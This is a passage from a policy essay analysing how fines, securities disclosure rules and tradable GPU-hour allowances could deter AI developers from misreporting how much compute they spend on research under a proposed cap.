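The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This fine can also apply if a developer responds to a Commission request with false information. But the Act doesn't require regular reports on compute by purpose, so the Commission would first have to ask for the figures.

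Rental prices allow a rough comparison of these penalties with the value of the compute. In May 2026, Semafor reported that bettors saw a 40% chance of Nvidia's B200 chip renting for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday. The B200's peak speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, which suggests a price of about $2.50 per H100-hour. The table applies that price to a developer with 1.2 million H100s, an amount that ChinaTalk compares to Anthropic's compute.

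| Share of a year's compute hidden | H100-hours | Rental value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 million | $263 million |
| 3% | 315 million | $788 million |
| 6% | 631 million | $1.6 billion |

If a California court treated all 26 reports in a year as separate violations, it could fine the developer at most $26 million, a tenth of the value in the first row. The maximum fine for one report equals the cost of renting about 1,200 chips, or 0.1% of the developer's supply, for two weeks.

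A developer with a turnover of $50 billion would face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, nearly as much as the value in the last row. But with a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be at most $150 million, less than the value of 1% of its compute.

Rental value overstates what a developer gains from a false report. Under the research cap, a developer that secretly uses its chips for research gives up the income from serving customers on them, so it gains only the research's value minus that income. Under a quota with allowances at 50 cents per GPU-hour, hiding 1% of a year's compute saves $53 million, still twice the maximum Californian penalty. At the same price and a 10% chance of detection, the European fine would deter a developer from hiding up to about 2.9% of its compute, but only if the Commission imposes the maximum of 3% of turnover. A sanction for each hidden GPU-hour,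 set at several times the allowance price, would suit a quota better because it would increase with the amount of compute hidden.

Larsen and Dean would later move the reports to a channel where false statements carry real liability, such as companies' financial disclosures. The enforcement director of America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in October that the agency would act on inaccurate statements to investors about AI, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so the warning could soon matter to it. But securities law protects investors, who might not care whether 2% of a company's compute went to research or to customers.

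Legal risk could still improve the reports. Larsen and Dean expect that chief executives and boards would order internal checks to avoid signing something false. They acknowledge that this wouldn't stop executives willing to lie, or employees who hid their work from them.

### What would happen if developers could trade

A regulator would have to issue allowances in GPU-hours to make the research cap tradable, because a developer can't sell or bank a percentage. Suppose Tern has 100 units of compute and a rival has 200. Under a 15% cap, Tern receives 15 research allowances and the rival receives 30 but needs only 20. Tern could buy the other ten and use 25 units of compute for research. Both developers would gain, and the regulator would learn from the price how much the cap was costing them.

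But total research would rise from 35 units to 45, because without trading the rival's ten spare allowances would have gone unused. If the danger comes mainly from the leading developer, trading could also undo much of the delay by letting that developer buy allowances the others don't need. A regulator could limit how many allowances any one developer may use, but that would make the market smaller.

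Trading would also give developers below the cap a reason to mislabel research. Without trading, the rival gains nothing by misclassifying research because it is well below its cap. If allowances sold for $10 each, it could report five units of research as customer service and earn $50 by selling five more allowances. Auditors would then have to check every developer's labels closely, even those of developers far below the cap. They could compare the reported customer service with the amount of text that customers paid for, although this would work less well for free services.

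A quota on all compute would avoid the labelling problem, but it would also limit the compute developers use to serve customers, which Larsen and Dean want to increase.

However, allowances would be valuable assets, so a developer that hid its compute use would also be misstating its assets or liabilities. Investors would have more reason to care about a false compute report, which would make financial disclosures a stronger means of enforcement.

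Developers probably couldn't set up such a market by themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American competition law could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. If the companies also divided up research allowances and sold them to each other, they would look even more like a cartel, so they would need a law authorising the trade.
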